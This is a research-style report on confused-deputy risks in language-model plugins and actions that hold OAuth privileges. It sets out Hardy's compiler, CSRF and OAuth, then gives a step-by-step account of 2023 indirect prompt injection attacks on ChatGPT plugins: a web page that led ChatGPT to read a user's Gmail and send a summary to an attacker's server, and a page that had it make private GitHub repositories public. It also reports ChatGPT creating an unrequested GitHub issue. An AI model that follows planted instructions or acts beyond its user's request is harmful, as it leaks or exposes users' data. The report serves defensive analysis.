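# Confused-deputy risks in language-model plugins and actions that hold OAuth or other elevated privileges

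## How a program can be made to misuse authority it holds for someone else

A deputy is a program that acts for others with authority they do not all share, such as a compiler on a shared computer or a browser logged in to a bank. It becomes a confused deputy when one party gets it to use authority it holds for another party or purpose. The problem predates the personal computer boom, but it has become pressing again because people now connect large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot, to their email, files, code and payments. This report calls any such connection an integration, a term that covers plugins, actions, connectors, apps and tool servers. An integration lets a model act with permissions that a person or an employer has lent it. The model also reads text from people who lack those permissions, and it sometimes follows instructions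 in that text.

### The compiler and the billing file

The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), an essay describing an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story "nearly true" because he changed some inessential details.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. Hardy and his colleagues also had the compiler record which language features people used, in a statistics file in SYSX. To let it write that file, they gave it a "home files license", which allowed it to write to any file in its own directory, including the billing records. A user who had learned the name of the billing file gave it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing.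 The operating system checked that the compiler held the license and opened the file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

No component malfunctioned. The operating system correctly identified the compiler as the program making the request, and the compiler did have permission to write in SYSX. It did not check who had chosen the file.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but the programmers wrote the output code before that name existed, and someone with proper access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The output code was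 correct when the programmers wrote it, and it became wrong when the compiler received its licence, even though the code itself had not changed.

Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources. The user who started it lent it the user's permissions, and its licence gave it others. It needed the licence to write statistics and the user's permissions to write debugging output, but it could not indicate which it was relying on. Security researchers call this ambient authority, meaning authority that applies to whatever a program requests, with nothing in the request to identify the permission behind it. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose one of its two "hats" before opening a file. With the user's hat on, a request for the billing file would have failed, as it should. But some applications soon needed more than two hats, and programs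 needed authority over things other than files. The last time Hardy wrote out the rules for opening a file, they required fourteen Boolean operators.

Hardy's preferred fix is the capability, a reference to a resource that includes permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and a user who wanted debugging output would give it a capability for the output file. A user with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for it to give, even if they knew the file's name. A Unix file descriptor, the number a program receives when it opens a file, works in roughly this way. Hardy was not a neutral judge, since his employer, Key Logic, had built an operating system on capabilities, but his diagnosis does not depend on that product. Mainstream systems mostly took a different approach, and on Unix and Windows a program still generally runs with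 all the permissions of the user who started it.

### Forged requests in the browser

The best-known later example is cross-site request forgery. A bank's website recognises a logged-in customer by a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser stores and, in the classic design, attaches to every request to the bank. Suppose the customer, still logged in, opens an attacker's page. Code on that page makes the browser send the bank a transfer request with the cookie attached. The request looks to the bank's server like an ordinary one from the customer, so the server makes the transfer, even though the attacker never learns the password or sees the cookie.

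Here the browser is the deputy and the cookie supplies the ambient authority. The usual remedy is for the bank to put a secret, unpredictable value in its own forms and reject any request that lacks it. The attacker's page cannot read that value, so it cannot forge a complete request. The value works partly like a capability, because making a transfer now requires a form issued by the bank as well as the cookie.

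### What a service can tell from an OAuth token

Language models often access outside accounts through OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorize one service to act on their account at another without sharing their password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with the older practice of sharing passwords. The outside application had to store the password, typically in readable form, and gained far wider access than it needed. A user who wanted to cut off one application had to change the password, which cut off all of them.

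Hardt's example is a woman who keeps photos at a photo-sharing site and wants a printing service to print some. In the most common arrangement, the printing service sends her browser to an authorisation server that the photo site trusts. She logs in there, so the printing service never handles her password. A consent screen names the application and the permissions it requests, such as reading or deleting photos, which are together called the scope. If she agrees, the server sends her browser back to the printing service with a short-lived code. The printing service exchanges the code for an access token, which it then presents with each request for photos. Because access tokens expire, the server may also issue a refresh token, which usually lives longer. The printing service sends the refresh token only to the authorisation server, to obtain new access tokens with the same scope or a narrower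 one. She doesn't need to be present for these renewals, so the printing service can still have access long after she agreed.

This is still the working standard. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) sets out a successor that keeps the same basic arrangement, but it was still a draft in October 2026.

When a printing service presents a user's token to a photo site, the site can check that the authorisation server granted access, that the grant has not expired, and that the scope covers the request, but not whether the user wanted these particular photos or asked for anything today. This hardly matters for the printing service, because its programmers decided in advance when the software fetches photos and which ones, but a language model makes that choice while it runs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli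 and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, points out that an ordinary scope for sending email does not specify the task, the recipient or any limit on the content. A mail service that receives such a token will treat a reply to a colleague the same way as a message that sends the user's tax return to a stranger.

Surapani and colleagues distinguish authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which determines whether the request is permitted. A token does much to establish who is making a request, but it specifies only coarsely what is permitted. Tymshare's operating system had a similar limitation. Extensions to OAuth can attach structured details of a single transaction to a token. But according to Surapani and colleagues, nobody has yet found a general way to tie a plain-language request to a permission that a server can enforce.

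OAuth also lets an application obtain a token on its own behalf, without involving a user. A service account is a credential that belongs to an application and not to the person using it. An outside service that receives a request under a service account can identify the application but, by default, cannot identify the user.

### How text becomes action

A language model on its own produces only text. To let it act, developers surround it with software that lists the available tools for the model and carries out the requests it writes. Each request to read or change something outside the model is a tool call. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a cycle in which the model writes a call that names an operation, such as sending an email, and its parameters, such as the recipient, and an execution layer passes the call to a program or an outside service. The result then joins the model's context,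 the running text from which it produces its next output, and the model writes another call or a final answer. People usually call a system that runs this loop an agent.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write one turn of the loop as

aₜ ~ f( · | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ )

where aₜ is the action at step t, f is the model, p is the user's prompt, Trₜ₋₁ is the record of earlier actions and what came back from each, and Mₜ is whatever the agent has stored in memory. Their running example is a cooking assistant. A user asks it to find a healthy recipe and order the ingredients, and it searches for recipes, checks the pantry and places an order. The user's request is p. The text of a recipe blog, which anybody might have written, ends up in Trₜ₋₁, alongside the pantry inventory and the user's own later replies. All of it stands to the right of the bar, and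 all of it can affect the next action. The tilde also matters, because it means the model draws its action from a probability distribution, so the same context can lead to different actions on different runs.

Many integrations now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in November 2024 for connecting language-model applications to servers that offer tools and data. Surapani and colleagues cite a study of public MCP repositories that counted 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which act on outside systems instead of only reading from them. An MCP server supplies a list of tools with their names, descriptions and parameters, and the application gives the list to the model. Calls and results use a common format, which makes it easy to add tools from many suppliers to one agent. The model also reads the descriptions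 as text, and a malicious supplier can write misleading ones.

Database engineers faced a similar mixture of commands and content and largely solved it. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a field on a web page, and careless software executes it. Engineers prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's input separately so that the database never executes the input. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models offer no equivalent separation. A model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from everything before it. Developers can mark some passages as data and train models to give the user's instructions priority. Both measures help, but the marks are only more text, and the training makes the right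 behaviour more likely without guaranteeing it. *LLM agents security duality*, a survey by Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), reaches much the same view, that a standard model works over one mixed context and has no built-in, verifiable way to tell which instructions carry privilege. David C cautiously concludes that the problem may never be fully mitigated, but his argument rests on how current models work and is not a proof.

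### Indirect prompt injection

Until early 2023, most work on prompt injection concerned people who typed hostile instructions into a chatbot themselves, to get around its restrictions or extract its hidden instructions. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) examined attacks in which someone other than the user supplies the text, which they called indirect prompt injection. The attacker places instructions in content the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model then follows them. The attacker needs no access to the victim's device or account, because the attack works if the victim's assistant retrieves the content.

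Greshake and colleagues showed that instructions planted in content a model reads can manipulate the model. They demonstrated the attack on Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4, as well as on code-completion tools and test applications they built themselves. Bing Chat's sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser could read the page the user had open, and instructions on that page influenced the model even when a human reader could not see them. The researchers also described delivering instructions by email, through code libraries and inside images. They noted that an attacker might only have to state a goal and let the model work out the steps. In one scenario, a personal assistant reads a hostile email, looks up private data and sends it out by email.

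Earlier work had mostly forecast this attack, but by 2026 assistants that read and send mail were ordinary products, and researchers had begun to measure what agents did under attack as well as what they said. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that fetched a preview of any web address in the user's message. The researchers asked it to summarise pages whose hidden metadata contained hostile instructions, and over 480 runs it sent private data to their collection server about 89% of the time. Checks that examined only the agent's final answer missed 95% of the successful attacks, because the answer was a harmless summary and the theft happened in a tool call. The 89% figure is not an estimate for current commercial assistants, because the model was a small open one, the private data was directly in its context, and the test software passed on the fetched text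 without cleaning it. The finding about missed attacks seems more likely to apply to those assistants, since checking only the final answer leaves tool calls unexamined.

### Two failures under one name

Writers on language models use "confused deputy" for two things that are worth keeping apart.

In one form of the problem, an outsider's text steers authority that the user lent to a program. For example, a user is allowed to read their own mail and send messages. A stranger is allowed to do neither, but the stranger's email can get the user's assistant to do both. *DelegateGuard* (2026) describes how an agent can be induced, through the content its user asked it to read, to exercise authority derived from that user for another party or purpose. Cross-site request forgery works similarly, in that a bank's customer is entitled to make a transfer, but the request comes from someone else's web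 page.

In the other failure, a user obtains through the agent something they are not allowed to have. This requires no hidden text or third party. For example, an employee asks the company's assistant for a file they are not permitted to see, and the assistant, which runs on a service account with wide access, fetches it. Hardy's compiler is another example, because the person who ran it also named the billing file. This failure is not indirect prompt injection as Siu and colleagues define it, since their definition requires an instruction from an unauthorised source and an action that does not fit the user's task. It can also happen between agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that lacks a permission and asks another agent, which has it, to act on its behalf. The second agent accepts the request as legitimate, in part because developers generally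 do not train models to question the authority of whoever sends the prompt.

The two cases need different checks. Comparing each request with the user's own permissions would stop the employee but not the stranger's email, since the user is entitled to take every step that the email causes. A filter for hostile instructions might catch the email, but it would not flag a polite request from an employee. Some deployments are open to both problems because outside text reaches an agent that holds more rights than the person using it.

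### Where the model case departs from Hardy's

Hardy's compiler had two sources of authority and no way to indicate which one it meant to use. The uncertainty in this classical problem is about which principal, meaning the person or organisation whose authority is involved, the deputy serves. Lan and colleagues argue that when an agent is exposed to prompt injection, the uncertainty is instead about what the principal intended. If a user asks for a summary of a page that contains instructions, the agent cannot reliably tell whether carrying them out is part of the job.

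The contrast is slightly overstated, because an injected agent also cannot reliably tell where an instruction came from. But intention adds a difficulty that Hardy did not face. People routinely ask assistants to follow instructions in documents, such as items on a to-do list or a reviewer's comments. Siu and colleagues give the example of an instruction to delete a particular file, worded identically in a legitimate clean-up and in an attack. The two cases differ only in who supplied the instruction and what the user was trying to do. A capability would limit which files the agent could access, but it would not determine whether the user wanted this one deleted.

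The other difference is that the model's decision is probabilistic. Hardy's compiler would have overwritten the billing file every time until it was correctly repaired, but a model that ignores a planted instruction in one test may follow it in the next. If an instruction has a 1% chance of working on each attempt, an attacker who makes a hundred independent attempts has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and failures can expose the attacker. David C recommends that operators log failed tool calls because an attacker will probably have to refine the attack before it works. Still, a low rate of successful attacks in testing offers little reassurance when anyone can send the agent an email.

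David C argues that engineers can fix a classical confused deputy, but that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy", so they can only reduce the likelihood of confusion and the damage it causes. He advises designers to rely on deterministic safeguards outside the model, and to treat an attacker with direct access to every tool the model can call as the worst case.

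## How web pages took control of ChatGPT plugins in 2023

In February 2023, when Greshake and colleagues described a personal assistant that leaks its user's data, few people had such an assistant. A month later OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT, which let outside developers connect the chatbot to their own services. Willison (2023), a software developer who keeps a log of prompt injection cases, noted the announcement on 23 March. According to Losey (2023), OpenAI began releasing plugins and web browsing to the public on 12 May. Within about a week, the security researcher Johann Rehberger had published a screenshot in which text on a web page caused ChatGPT to read a user's email and send a summary to an outside server.

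Users enabled the plugins they wanted, and ChatGPT decided which of them to call during a conversation. Both of Rehberger's main demonstrations depend on this.

### The flight search

Rehberger started with a harmless demonstration. *ChatGPT Plugins*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, shows ChatGPT fetching a web page that contained an instruction to look for flights. ChatGPT then used the Expedia plugin to run the search, although the user had asked only to see the page. The post probably dates from mid-May, because it mentions an experiment with YouTube transcripts from "the other day", and Willison (2023) linked to that experiment on 15 May in *Indirect Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts*.

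The search used only a little time and computing, but it showed that one plugin's output could trigger another plugin. Rehberger pointed out that a plugin for buying groceries would have spent money. He tentatively suggested the name "cross-plugin request forgery" for attacks in which injected text makes the model call a plugin the user did not ask for. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes the case, and PromptRiskDB's *ChatGPT Conversation Exfiltration*, a copy of that record, lists the Expedia call under privilege escalation. That label fits if privilege means the use of somebody else's tools, but the page's author obtained no password or token.

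Most of the same post describes how an attacker could extract data from a conversation. ChatGPT displayed images automatically, so injected text could make it write an image address on the attacker's server with part of the conversation added to the end. ChatGPT's interface then requested the image, which sent the whole address to that server. Rehberger reported this to OpenAI on 9 April and learned that OpenAI considered it a feature and planned no change. OpenAI later added a check on image addresses, but *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024), a review of his own findings, describes mobile apps that were still exposed in December 2024.

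### From a web page to the user's email

The email demonstration combined these two findings. In *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, Willison (2023) linked to the screenshot on 19 May and called it the first working attack of this kind on ChatGPT plugins that he had seen. Rehberger had not yet released the injected text. He published his full account, *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, on Embrace The Red after Microsoft's Build conference in late May, which the post mentions.

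For a serious test he needed a plugin that could act as the user, and he chose Zapier's. Zapier links thousands of online services so that an event in one can trigger an action in another. Once a user had granted access, typically through OAuth, ChatGPT could use the plugin to read their mail, Google Drive files and Slack messages. The attack had six steps.

1. The attacker puts instructions on a web page. This takes authority over the text and nothing else. Rehberger wrote his instructions to work in the middle of an ordinary page, so that anyone able to add text to someone else's site could use the same method.
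2. The user asks ChatGPT to read the page, and ChatGPT calls WebPilot, a plugin that fetches web pages. Both are acting on the user's request. The page is public, so WebPilot needs no credential.
3. WebPilot returns the text of the page, and ChatGPT starts to follow the instructions in it. Nobody grants or transfers a permission at this point. ChatGPT has the same tools as before, but the attacker is now choosing how it uses them.
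4. ChatGPT calls Zapier, which fetches the latest email from Gmail under the access the user has granted. ChatGPT summarises the email and encodes the summary so that it can form part of a web address. Only this step draws on the user's private authority.
5. ChatGPT attaches the summary to an address on the attacker's server. It is only composing text, for which it needs no permission.
6. ChatGPT calls WebPilot again, with the new address. WebPilot requests it on the user's behalf, as it would any page, and the attacker's server receives the summary along with the request.

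Each of these calls looks normal on its own. WebPilot fetched two addresses, as it was designed to do. Zapier received a request for a recent email from an account the user had connected, and Gmail accepted a valid grant. Sacra's investor research report *Zapier's 100x LLM opportunity* gives a request for "my last email from Jeff" as an example of normal use, and Zapier reported that customers were answering their email from inside ChatGPT.

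Chaining calls was normal too. *Plug-in Policies (irrelevant, unnecessary, or deceptive terms or instructions)*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, includes a user's description of how this worked. ChatGPT read each plugin's response, decided whether it called for action, looked for a suitable active plugin, and repeated this until nothing remained to do. The description isn't OpenAI's, but it agrees with what Rehberger saw. ChatGPT's own part is the hardest to call correct, since OpenAI certainly didn't intend it to follow instructions from web pages. Still, it was reading a result and working out what to do next, which was what made plugins useful.

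Rehberger compares the attack to cross-site request forgery, but the secret form value that protects a bank's customers would not help here, because ChatGPT itself writes the request and will include whatever the plugin normally requires. Browsers usually keep the reply from the attacker, whereas ChatGPT reads it and can pass it on. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* notes that calls that only read data are therefore also at risk.

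This shows that the attack was possible against ChatGPT in May 2023, but not how often it would have worked. Rehberger ran it on his own accounts and published a successful result, without saying how many attempts he made. He also had ChatGPT print a line saying that it was reading the user's email, which a real attacker would leave out. A victim needed to have both plugins switched on, to have connected a mailbox, and to send ChatGPT to the attacker's page. Perhaps few people met those conditions. In June, Willison passed on a reported remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that plugins had not yet found product-market fit.

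### Why Zapier asked for approval outside the chat

By the time Rehberger published his explanation, Zapier had added what he calls an authenticated confirmation. In *How to avoid Cross Plugin Request Forgery?*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, Saif says that users approve each request on Zapier's website. Rehberger's 2024 review describes the fix more narrowly, as a confirmation before sending an email. A confirmation only before sending would not have stopped his own attack, in which Zapier only read an email, so the 2023 descriptions are probably more accurate.

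ChatGPT already asked for permission sometimes, but Rehberger's injected text told it not to. Any confirmation inside the chat is weak because the model decides whether to ask, and whether the user has agreed, from a context that already contains the attacker's text. A confirmation link is only slightly safer, since Embrace The Red points out that an attacker could instruct ChatGPT to click any link in the conversation. With WebPilot switched on, ChatGPT had a tool for opening links.

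Zapier therefore needed proof that the approval came from the user. The user's browser can provide it, because the user is logged in to Zapier there. WebPilot has no such login, so if ChatGPT had sent it to the approval page, Zapier would have had no reason to treat the visit as consent. Much like the bank's secret form value, the approval requires something the attacker's text cannot get the deputy to produce. It also shows that the user wants this particular request carried out now, which the OAuth grant could not show.

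Saif, who was concerned about a plugin with access to email, thought the extra step made the product worse to use and asked whether anyone had found a middle ground. The first person to reply suggested he look at OpenAI's careers page. Another participant said that if easy solutions existed, developers would already be using them.

The protection also depends on the user noticing that a request is suspicious. Someone who asked for a summary of a web page has an obvious reason to refuse a request for access to their mailbox. The same request is much easier to approve without scrutiny when the user is already sorting email.

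### Chat with Code

Rehberger's second demonstration involved GitHub, where programmers store code in public or private repositories. The plugin he used, Chat with Code, was one of 51 he found in ChatGPT's store that used OAuth. Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* probably appeared in June 2023 or shortly after, since it describes OpenAI's June 2023 post about functions as recent.

The plugin gave ChatGPT unusual freedom. Its developer called it a "meta plugin" in notes preserved by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. ChatGPT chose a function from Octokit, a general library for controlling GitHub, and filled in the details itself, rather than picking from a fixed list of operations drawn up by the developer. Logging in to GitHub was optional, but users who did so gave the plugin access to their private repositories. In practice, ChatGPT could then do anything in the account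 that the user's permissions allowed.

The user again had ChatGPT read a web page through WebPilot, and ChatGPT followed instructions in the page's text. Rehberger made two versions of the attack. In the milder one, ChatGPT created a new repository in the user's account and opened an issue, GitHub's term for a bug report or discussion item, in every private repository. In the second, it changed all the user's private repositories to public. Rehberger took the instructions for the second version offline and left the milder one up for readers to try at their own risk.

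The email attack leaked data without changing the mailbox. It had to send the summary out to succeed, so it could still be stopped after Zapier had returned the email, for instance by blocking WebPilot's second request. The GitHub attack changed the account itself and did not need to send any data out. Once the private repositories were made public, anyone could read the code without further help from ChatGPT. The owner would be more likely to notice this than a silent copy of an email and could make the repositories private again, but could not recall copies that other people had already taken. Rehberger's 2024 review classifies the GitHub case as a loss of confidentiality, although ChatGPT caused it by changing a setting.

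Requiring user approval only before a plugin changes data would have caught the GitHub attack but could easily have missed the email one. Microsoft later adopted a similar default for plugins in Microsoft 365 Copilot, where users can normally choose "always allow" for calls that fetch data but not for calls that create, alter or delete it. If the mailbox request and the outgoing web request both counted as fetches, a user who had chosen "always allow" for each would have seen no warning.

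Rehberger also suspected that an attacker might not need WebPilot, because the injected text could arrive through Chat with Code itself. He was still investigating this when he wrote. If he was right, the term "cross-plugin" fits his demonstrations but is too narrow for the problem, and a user could not have avoided it by switching off browsing.

The only report from outside Rehberger's own tests came from a Reddit user, who described ChatGPT creating a GitHub issue that nobody had requested while Chat with Code and a link-reading plugin were both enabled. Embrace The Red treats it as an apparent accident, and nothing in the account points to an attacker. The report is therefore weak evidence of real attacks, but it suggests that ChatGPT could make unrequested changes even without hostile text, which was serious enough for OpenAI to remove the plugin soon afterwards. Neither the GitHub demonstration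 nor the email one has a reported success rate. By 25 July, the trade press was warning of greater harm. WinBuzzer's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Plugins Pose Security and Privacy Risks* (2023), summarising an article in *Wired*, said that attackers might install malware or take control of a user's computer, whereas Rehberger's two demonstrations reached only online accounts.

### Who could have acted

Embrace The Red ends its account of the email attack with six proposals. Rehberger doesn't always say who should carry them out, but that is mostly clear from how plugins worked.

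| Proposal | Who had to act |
|---|---|
| By default, one plugin's output cannot trigger another plugin, especially for high-stakes operations; a person stays in the loop | OpenAI, which controlled how ChatGPT chained calls |
| The user can see which plugin ChatGPT is about to call and what data it will send, and possibly edit the data first | OpenAI to build the display, users to read it |
| Plugins have a security contract and a threat model that set out each party's duties | OpenAI to write them, developers to follow them |
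| ChatGPT does not trust plugins, and plugins do not blindly trust calls from ChatGPT | OpenAI for the first part, developers for the second |
| Plugins that handle personal data or act as the user count as high stakes | OpenAI when reviewing plugins, developers when designing them, users when enabling them |
| One model handles outside text in isolation, and a separate model controls the tools | OpenAI |

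The last proposal draws on Willison's "dual LLM" pattern, in which the model that can call tools never reads the untrusted text directly.

Users could do little except be careful. Rehberger's earlier post advised them to use plugins only with data they fully trusted, which would rule out most of the web and defeat most of the purpose of WebPilot. Developers could protect their own plugins, as Zapier did, but each had to do it separately. Rehberger wrote privately to many of them, but some never answered and some had listed web addresses that no longer worked. He also contacted OpenAI about these problems at least four times, with what he describes as little or no success.

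OpenAI introduced a rule that plugins must obtain the user's confirmation before taking an action. A forum member's reply to Dariel in *This plugin's service doesn't align with ChatGPT's accepted use cases* lists what appear to be the store's requirements. The list gives Zapier as the example to follow and requires OAuth for any plugin that acts in the world. Developers had to implement the confirmation step themselves, and Rehberger found that the store was still listing plugins that ignored the rule. The OAuth rule established whose account a plugin was using, but that was not in question in either attack.

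OpenAI ended the plugin programme before there was a general fix. According to Zapier, users could not start new conversations with its plugin from 19 March 2024, and existing conversations stopped working on 9 April. OpenAI replaced plugins with actions, which let developers mark an operation as consequential so that ChatGPT would ask the user before running it. Rehberger wrote in December 2024 that actions had the same problem.

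OpenAI now uses the word "plugins" again, for integrations built on MCP servers. *Security & Privacy*, its current guidance for developers, takes a position close to Rehberger's, that developers should assume prompt injection will reach their servers. It tells them to check OAuth scopes on every tool call and to require human confirmation for irreversible operations. OpenAI also requires labels that show which actions need extra caution. The scope check would probably have stopped neither of the 2023 attacks, because the users' grants covered both reading the mailbox and changing the repositories. Confirmation might have stopped both, if the mail plugin's developer had classified reading an email as irreversible.

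## How many ChatGPT plugins used OAuth: the 2023 count

Rehberger's two demonstrations each needed a plugin with access to a private account. To estimate how many such plugins existed, he downloaded the metadata of every plugin in ChatGPT's store and counted those that supported OAuth. Embrace The Red reports that 51 of the store's 445 approved plugins (11.5%) used OAuth when he last checked.

The post does not date the count. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) used 268 plugins that the store listed on 6 June 2023, so Rehberger probably counted later, when the store had grown by about two-thirds.

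Plugins that used OAuth were easy to count because each plugin's authentication method was in one field of its manifest, a standard file that every developer had to supply. The manifest also gave the plugin's name, a description and the address of the API to which ChatGPT sent requests. *Security study based on the Chatgpt plugin system* (Ren, 2024), a master's thesis at the University of Queensland, describes three authentication methods. Some plugins accepted requests without authentication, others required a bearer token (a credential that works for whoever presents it), and the rest used OAuth.

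Rehberger counted plugins that used OAuth because such a plugin probably acts as the user in some way and may have access to personal data or infrastructure. By that reasoning, about fifty plugins in the store acted with the user's authority. A web page that took control of ChatGPT could have tried to use any of them that the user had enabled.

The count does not show that all 51 were exploitable. Over several weeks Rehberger tested "a few" plugins and found more that were open to cross-plugin request forgery, which could let an attacker reach personal information, steal secrets or run code on remote machines. He does not say how many he tested or what share were vulnerable. Even with those figures, it would be hard to estimate a rate for the whole group, because vulnerability researchers tend to start with the plugins most likely to have flaws. A plugin could also use OAuth and be fairly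 well protected. Zapier's was presumably among the 51 whether or not it had added its confirmation step by then.

### What the OAuth filter caught and missed

Sometimes a plugin uses OAuth only to log people in. Iqbal and colleagues point out that a plugin could require an unnecessary login, for instance to read the news, so that its developer could tie users' activity to an email address. Such a plugin would meet Rehberger's test, but an attacker who controlled ChatGPT could do little with it.

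The best evidence of how common this was is Ren's examination of the scopes in OAuth plugins' manifests. Almost half (47.9%) left the scope blank or did not state it. Another 12.7% asked for broad access to everything the service offered, 9.9% for permission to read and write, and 15.5% for identity or email details. These percentages are consistent with a total of 71 plugins, so the groups would have contained about 34, 9, 7 and 11 plugins.

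Few of the plugins clearly used OAuth only for login. In the identity group, four apparently asked only for an email address and two only for a basic profile. But another plugin in that group could change the user's public playlists, and one had access to a social media account. A blank scope doesn't show whether a plugin used OAuth only for login, because the OAuth standard allows a server to apply its own default when an application requests no particular permission. Ren reproduces the manifest of one plugin that runs snippets of code and has a blank scope.

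Even a stated scope may not show what a plugin can access. One plugin's scope was "nla:exposed_actions". Zapier called its interface for language models Natural Language Actions, or NLA, so this was almost certainly the plugin that Rehberger used to read email. Its access depended on which accounts the user had connected to Zapier, and the scope listed none of them.

On the whole, these figures support Rehberger's assumption, because few plugins clearly used OAuth only for sign-in. But half the scopes are missing, so they don't confirm it.

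The filter also missed plugins that gained elevated access to users' systems without OAuth. Iqbal and colleagues found two that managed remote servers over SSH, a protocol for logging in to another computer. AutoInfra1 had users add its key to their server's list of authorised keys and then asked for the server's address. ChatSSHPlug asked for the user's password or private key. Either method let the plugin's developer log in and take over the machine, which is more than many OAuth grants allow. Iqbal and colleagues suggest OAuth as a safer way to offer this kind of service. The true number of plugins with dangerous access could therefore have been lower or higher than 51.

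If reviewers had strictly applied the store's authentication rule for plugins that act on a user's behalf, few powerful plugins would have lacked authentication, and the filter would have been more reliable. Rehberger had reason to doubt that reviewers were so strict, given his experience with another of the store's rules.

### The confirmation rule and the removal of Chat with Code

OpenAI had said it would reject any plugin that broke its rule on user confirmation. As Iqbal and colleagues describe it, the rule covered requests that might alter the user's data, so it would not apply to a plugin that only read email. Rehberger welcomed the rule but cited Chat with Code as evidence that reviewers were not enforcing it. OpenAI had approved that plugin even though it changed users' GitHub accounts without asking them.

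One approved plugin shows that the review could fail, but not how often it did. Iqbal and colleagues also thought that OpenAI did not fully enforce its restrictions, based on anecdotal reports and developers' experience. At least one developer had told OpenAI about a problem that only OpenAI could fix and had seen no fix. This evidence supports a general complaint about weak oversight better than it supports Rehberger's specific complaint about confirmation.

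The rule was also hard to check. No standard manifest field recorded whether a plugin asked the user first, so a reviewer would have had to install the plugin and try its functions. The plugin's code ran on the developer's own server, where the developer could change it after approval. OpenAI said it would remove plugins that changed, but it could do so only if it detected the change.

After the Reddit report that Chat with Code had created an unrequested GitHub issue, the subject reached the front page of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. Embrace The Red says OpenAI removed the plugin from ChatGPT a few hours later because it broke the rule on user confirmation.

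OpenAI eventually applied the rule and removed the plugin, but its review process deserves little credit because the reviewers had let the plugin into the store. The removal dealt with only one plugin. Rehberger wrote that others remained vulnerable, and that contacting their developers one by one no longer worked because the store was growing so quickly.

### Academic audits of the same store

Iqbal and colleagues read the manifests and API descriptions of the 268 plugins, along with a few that appeared later. They noted what each plugin did, whether it required the user to link an account and what data it collected. When a plugin looked capable of an attack, they installed it and tried the suspicious function. By the end of July 2023 they had found 27 plugins that could hijack a user's account on another service, 35 that could harvest user data and two that could take over a user's machine.

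Those 27 plugins are 10.1% of the 268, which is close to Rehberger's 11.5%, but probably by coincidence. Iqbal and colleagues mostly studied what a malicious or hacked plugin could do to its user. Their account-hijacking category covers abuse of an OAuth grant, but also fake login pages and plugins that copied another plugin's name. In Rehberger's attacks, the plugins were legitimate and the instructions came from a web page. The six plugins that could take over the ChatGPT session, for instance through instructions in their own descriptions, are a closer match to those attacks. Iqbal and colleagues don't claim that any of these developers meant harm, and they acknowledge that bugs or poor design could explain their findings.

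OpenAI told Iqbal and colleagues that the issues posed no security risk to its platform. The researchers replied that the issues put users and plugins at risk as well as the platform.

A larger audit, *Exploring ChatGPT App Ecosystem* (Yan, Wan and colleagues, 2024), collected details of 1,038 plugins in the store's last months, between November 2023, when it stopped accepting new plugins, and April 2024. Rehberger had taken his metadata from ChatGPT, whereas Yan and colleagues started from the link to each plugin's legal terms, guessed where on the developer's site the manifest might be, and found 368 manifests. They then sent requests to the plugins' APIs, bypassing ChatGPT, and 173 plugins returned meaningful data. Of these, 141 required no authentication, and the other 32 had an authentication method that should have blocked outsiders.

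Ren, one of the co-authors, used nearly the same data for the thesis, with 1,033 plugins and 373 manifests, and broke down the authentication methods further. The thesis counts 239 plugins with no authentication, 70 with OAuth and 34 with bearer tokens. That puts OAuth at about 20% of the 343 plugins. (The thesis prints 24.4%, but its three percentages add up to well over 100.)

Ren's data doesn't establish that OAuth had become more common, even though a fifth is nearly double Rehberger's share. Ren had readable manifests for only about a third of the store, and developers who left a manifest where a script could find it may not be typical. Absolute numbers are safer to compare. If Ren identified the plugins correctly, the store had at least 70 that used OAuth by early 2024, up from 51 in mid-2023.

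The search may have matched some plugins to the wrong manifests. It found a single manifest for 17 plugins from one developer, MixerBox. That file describes a television guide with no authentication, but MixerBox's plugins included assistants for Google Calendar and Google Drive, which almost certainly needed access to the user's account. It seems more likely that the script found one manifest on the developer's site and assigned it to every plugin whose legal terms were also there than that MixerBox used one manifest for all 17, as Ren concludes. Yan and colleagues list 18 MixerBox plugins among the 173 that answered outside requests, so that total may count one API many times.

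Ren also reports that 27 of the 70 OAuth plugins answered requests from outside ChatGPT, apparently without checking the login that their own manifests specified. This fault differs from the one Rehberger exploited, because an outsider who can reach the plugin directly doesn't need to mislead ChatGPT. Stricter token checks would have fixed this fault but would not have stopped Rehberger's attacks.

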